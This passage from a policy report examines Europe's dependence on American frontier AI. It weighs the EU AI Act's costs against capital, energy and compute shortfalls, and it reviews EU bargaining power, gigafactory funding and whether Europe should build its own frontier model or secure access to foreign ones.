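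Other business statements focus more on resources. *An Ambitious Agenda for European AI* (2025), a business programme, accepts that "we cannot compete in every domain" and aims for Europe to lead in adopting AI, supported by energy and computing infrastructure. Mistral AI's *European AI* asks for a fast-track "AI Blue Card" visa for researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. These companies would benefit from the policies they propose, so their statements show what they want more reliably than what has held Europe back. Likewise, a complaint about the Act shows that a firm finds the rules burdensome, but not that it would have built a frontier model without them.

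### What else explains the gap

The Act's compute thresholds and open-source exemption spare most small developers the heaviest duties, so most European firms would pay far less than the €50 million in the example.

However, these exemptions help least with frontier models, where Europe's dependence is greatest. A start-up that stays well below the threshold avoids most of the cost but is unlikely to build a replacement for an American frontier model. A European developer that tries to catch up will probably cross the threshold and take on the same four duties as OpenAI, with less revenue to pay for them.

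The timing of the rules is stronger evidence for the Act's defenders. American companies were already ahead when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, researchers at the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, concluded that the Act was unlikely to explain Europe's lag because many of its provisions had not yet taken effect. They pointed instead to fragmented capital markets, energy costs, difficulty keeping talent, and access to computing power and data.

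Expectations of the Act cannot explain much of the decline in Europe's cloud companies, because the decline goes back to 2017, the Commission did not propose the Act until 2021, and the Act does not regulate cloud services as such. Investors could still have reacted before the Act applied, either to the proposal or to the 2023 debate among legislators over rules for general-purpose models.

Capital and electricity are more obvious obstacles. EU start-ups attract only 6% of the world's venture funding for AI, according to Negele and colleagues. Industrial electricity cost 158% more in the EU than in the United States in 2023, and new data centres around Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin wait an average of seven to ten years for a grid connection, The Innovator reports.

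The wait for power is probably a bigger problem than its price. Training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes about 20 million chip-hours. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, the run uses 30 gigawatt-hours of electricity. That costs €2.4 million at an invented American price of €80 per megawatt-hour, and €6.2 million at a price 158% higher. The extra €3.8 million is less than a tenth of the run's €40 million bill for chip time. An investor might accept that extra cost, but not a data centre that has no power until 2034.

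Britain is a rough comparison because it has no equivalent of the Act, yet it still depends on American suppliers. Google has owned DeepMind, the famous British AI laboratory, since 2014, and British users lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else. One country is a small sample, but this fits the view that capital and computing power affect dependence more than the rules do.

This evidence explains the existing gap better than it predicts the future. If a European developer raises enough money to approach the frontier, compliance costs and legal uncertainty will affect it more than they have affected European companies so far.

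### Whether the Act gives Europe bargaining power

Some supporters of the Act see it as a source of independence. The Future Society argues that regulation gives Europe some control over how AI develops and that aggressive deregulation would weaken its bargaining position, according to The Innovator's summary of the group's report.

Information is the most modest part of this case. The Act requires suppliers to explain their models to downstream developers, so the Lyon company can compare models more easily and prepare to switch, but this helps only if a good alternative already exists. Similarly, the AI Office may learn from a Model Report what a developer plans for the next six months, but knowing about a planned change doesn't give Europe a right to keep the old model.

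The EU has bargaining power with model providers because it has about 450 million consumers and the Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. The credibility of that threat depends on what customers would use instead.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example makes €1.2 billion a year in Europe, and its customers there gain €3 billion a year from the model beyond what they pay. If a rival's model would give them €2.8 billion, losing the developer's model would cost them only €200 million a year, much less than it would cost the developer. If the next best model would give them only €500 million, they would lose €2.5 billion a year and quickly complain to their governments, so the developer could reasonably doubt that the Commission would go through with removing the model.

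The EU therefore has real power over a single American developer as long as others compete for the same customers. This competition can be useful to the EU. In May, for example, OpenAI offered ENISA access when Anthropic had not yet granted it. The EU has much less power over the US government, which can restrict several American suppliers at once. Good Chinese open models strengthen Europe's position by giving buyers an alternative, although a power company may not want to rely on them.

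The Act also limits what the Commission can bargain for, because it gives the Commission no power to take a safe, compliant model off the market if its developer refuses to serve a hospital or leaves Europeans out of a trial.

Europe has another possible source of leverage in ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* by Stanciuc (2026) reports on a proposal that willing member states use such chokepoints. Negele and colleagues doubt that using them would achieve much in practice, because of geopolitical sensitivities and because partners may worry about powerful AI spreading.

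A Dutch ban on ASML's exports would also take effect slowly, because chip factories could keep using the machines they already have, perhaps for years. The US government, by contrast, cut off Fable 5 in an evening. A long ban would reduce the supply of chips that Europe itself needs. ASML is therefore more useful for deterring a lasting cut-off than for ending a sudden one.

RAND, an American research organisation, suggests a less confrontational version of the idea, which it calls "strategic indispensability". The EU would build infrastructure that other countries' AI industries need and use it to negotiate continued access to chips and frontier models, rather than try to control the whole supply chain. The Future Society's director, Nick Moës, proposes that EU countries negotiate AI contracts together, perhaps with other countries such as Brazil. Joint buying could secure better prices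 and longer notice periods, though no contract could override an export order.

### The experts' advice and the Frontier AI Initiative

The AI Office also helps develop European AI. On 23 April 2026, it held the first meeting of its Expert Forum on Frontier AI, which brought together developers, investors, researchers and government representatives. On 15 July, the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarised advice from more than 100 experts.

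The experts considered less advanced models an "imperfect substitute" for frontier ones. They said the most urgent priorities for the next two years were computing infrastructure and the energy to power it. They also wanted more capital for growing companies, better ways to attract and keep talent, and legal certainty about how copyright and data protection law apply to training data.

The last request partly supports critics of EU regulation, though it concerns copyright and data protection more than the Act's safety duties. The experts also counted Europe's regulatory strength as a source of leverage, along with its market size and industrial base. The report does not represent the Commission's official position.

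The forum's advice is meant to inform the Frontier AI Initiative, a plan by France, Germany and the Commission to develop advanced models in Europe. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* described the plan as the world's best-funded non-profit AI project and expected it to start in the first quarter of 2026. But in late April the AI Office was still asking experts what the initiative should do, and in July it was sorting their recommendations by priority. The Innovator's summary of The Future Society's report welcomes the initiative but calls it "currently underpowered".

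In its July action plan on cybersecurity, the Commission estimated that building frontier capability in Europe would cost "hundreds of billions of euro" and said governments could pay only part of that, according to The Record. The two examples of public investment it gave total €300 million. Meta's expected capital spending this year is about $125 billion, or roughly €300 million a day.

### Money for infrastructure

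The EU's other programmes are larger, but much of the money is not yet committed:

| Programme | Money | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apply AI Strategy (October 2025), to get companies and public bodies to use AI | About €1 billion from existing programmes | Under way |
| AI factories, which give smaller firms and researchers computing time and advice | Part of wider supercomputing budgets | 19 in 16 countries, most due to be running by the end of the year |
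| Tech Sovereignty Package (June 2026) | Targets: €200 billion for data centres (by 2036), €120 billion for chips, €100 billion for gigafactories, AI and cloud services, €2 billion for open-source software | Two strategies and two proposed laws |
| AI gigafactories (July 2026) | Up to €10 billion public and at least €20 billion private | Tender still open for some sites |

Adoption programmes can increase dependence. The EU AI Policy Monitor's *EU launches strategy to foster ‘sovereign’ AI ecosystem* criticised the Apply AI Strategy for leaving out chips and cloud services, where Europe relies most on American companies. If the strategy leads a thousand factories to use AI and most of them rent American models, European industry becomes more productive but also more vulnerable to losing access to those models.

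The Tech Sovereignty Package addresses that omission. It contains the Chips Act 2.0, the Cloud and AI Development Act, an open-source strategy and a plan for AI in the energy system, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026). Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026) explains that the Chips Act 2.0 would limit permitting to 12 months. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* notes that the headline sums are mostly targets for money the EU hopes to mobilise, using public funds to attract private investors. The Commission was still taking comments on the cloud law in September.

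The gigafactories are the most concrete project. Seven are planned, four with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000, for a total of at least 600,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). If the chips were no faster than the H100s in the earlier examples, one of the smaller sites could train the 400-billion-parameter model in about 11 days. A model that needed ten times as much compute would occupy the whole site for nearly four months, and many other customers would want to use it.

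The EU and member states will use the public money to buy computing time, making the project less risky for private investors by giving it a large first customer. Open Future says the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Most of the rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and still needs governments' agreement.

The timetable for the AI gigafactory tender has already slipped. In March 2026 the industry group EAIF (2026) warned that member states would struggle to commit money in time. In November the organisers moved one deadline from 12 November to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The deadline for the other part of the tender was 3 December. The original plan was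 to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, so in the second half of 2028 at best.

A gigafactory would let the Lyon company rent computers from a European operator, so an American cloud company could no longer cut it off. The chips will probably still be American, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm (european.cloud, 2026). The US government could therefore still stop the operator from buying replacements. EAIF also wants European users to have priority, because it fears that the large American cloud companies could otherwise buy the capacity that European taxpayers helped to fund.

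### Build a frontier model or secure access to one

On 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a plan to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030. He also wants a European chip design house and European models for research and cybersecurity, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). He thinks Europe has 12 to 18 months to gain momentum. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports that his proposals also include simpler rules and faster certification. The plan isn't binding, and the public can comment on it until 22 January 2027, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026).

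To triple its share of the world's capacity, Europe would need far more than three times what it has now, because other countries are building too. If the world's total grew fivefold by 2030, Europe would need 15 times its present capacity.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) sets the same 15% target. It is an independent project that the EU neither funded nor commissioned, and its contributors include the economists Philippe Aghion and Monika Schnitzer. Margrethe Vestager, the EU's former competition commissioner, backs it and says that Europe must not become "a playground for foreign powers", according to Stanciuc. Even so, the strategy focuses on guaranteed access to foreign frontier models, because a successful European one would cost so much.

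Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took a similar position in September, when she said Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to gain the most value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when European AI was described as "essential to Europe's ...".

Buying access is much cheaper and gives European companies better models sooner, but that access is hard to guarantee. Anthropic or OpenAI could promise by contract not to cut off European customers, but neither could keep that promise under an export order like the one in June. A weaker European or open model, already installed on computers in Europe, would at least keep essential services running until access returned.
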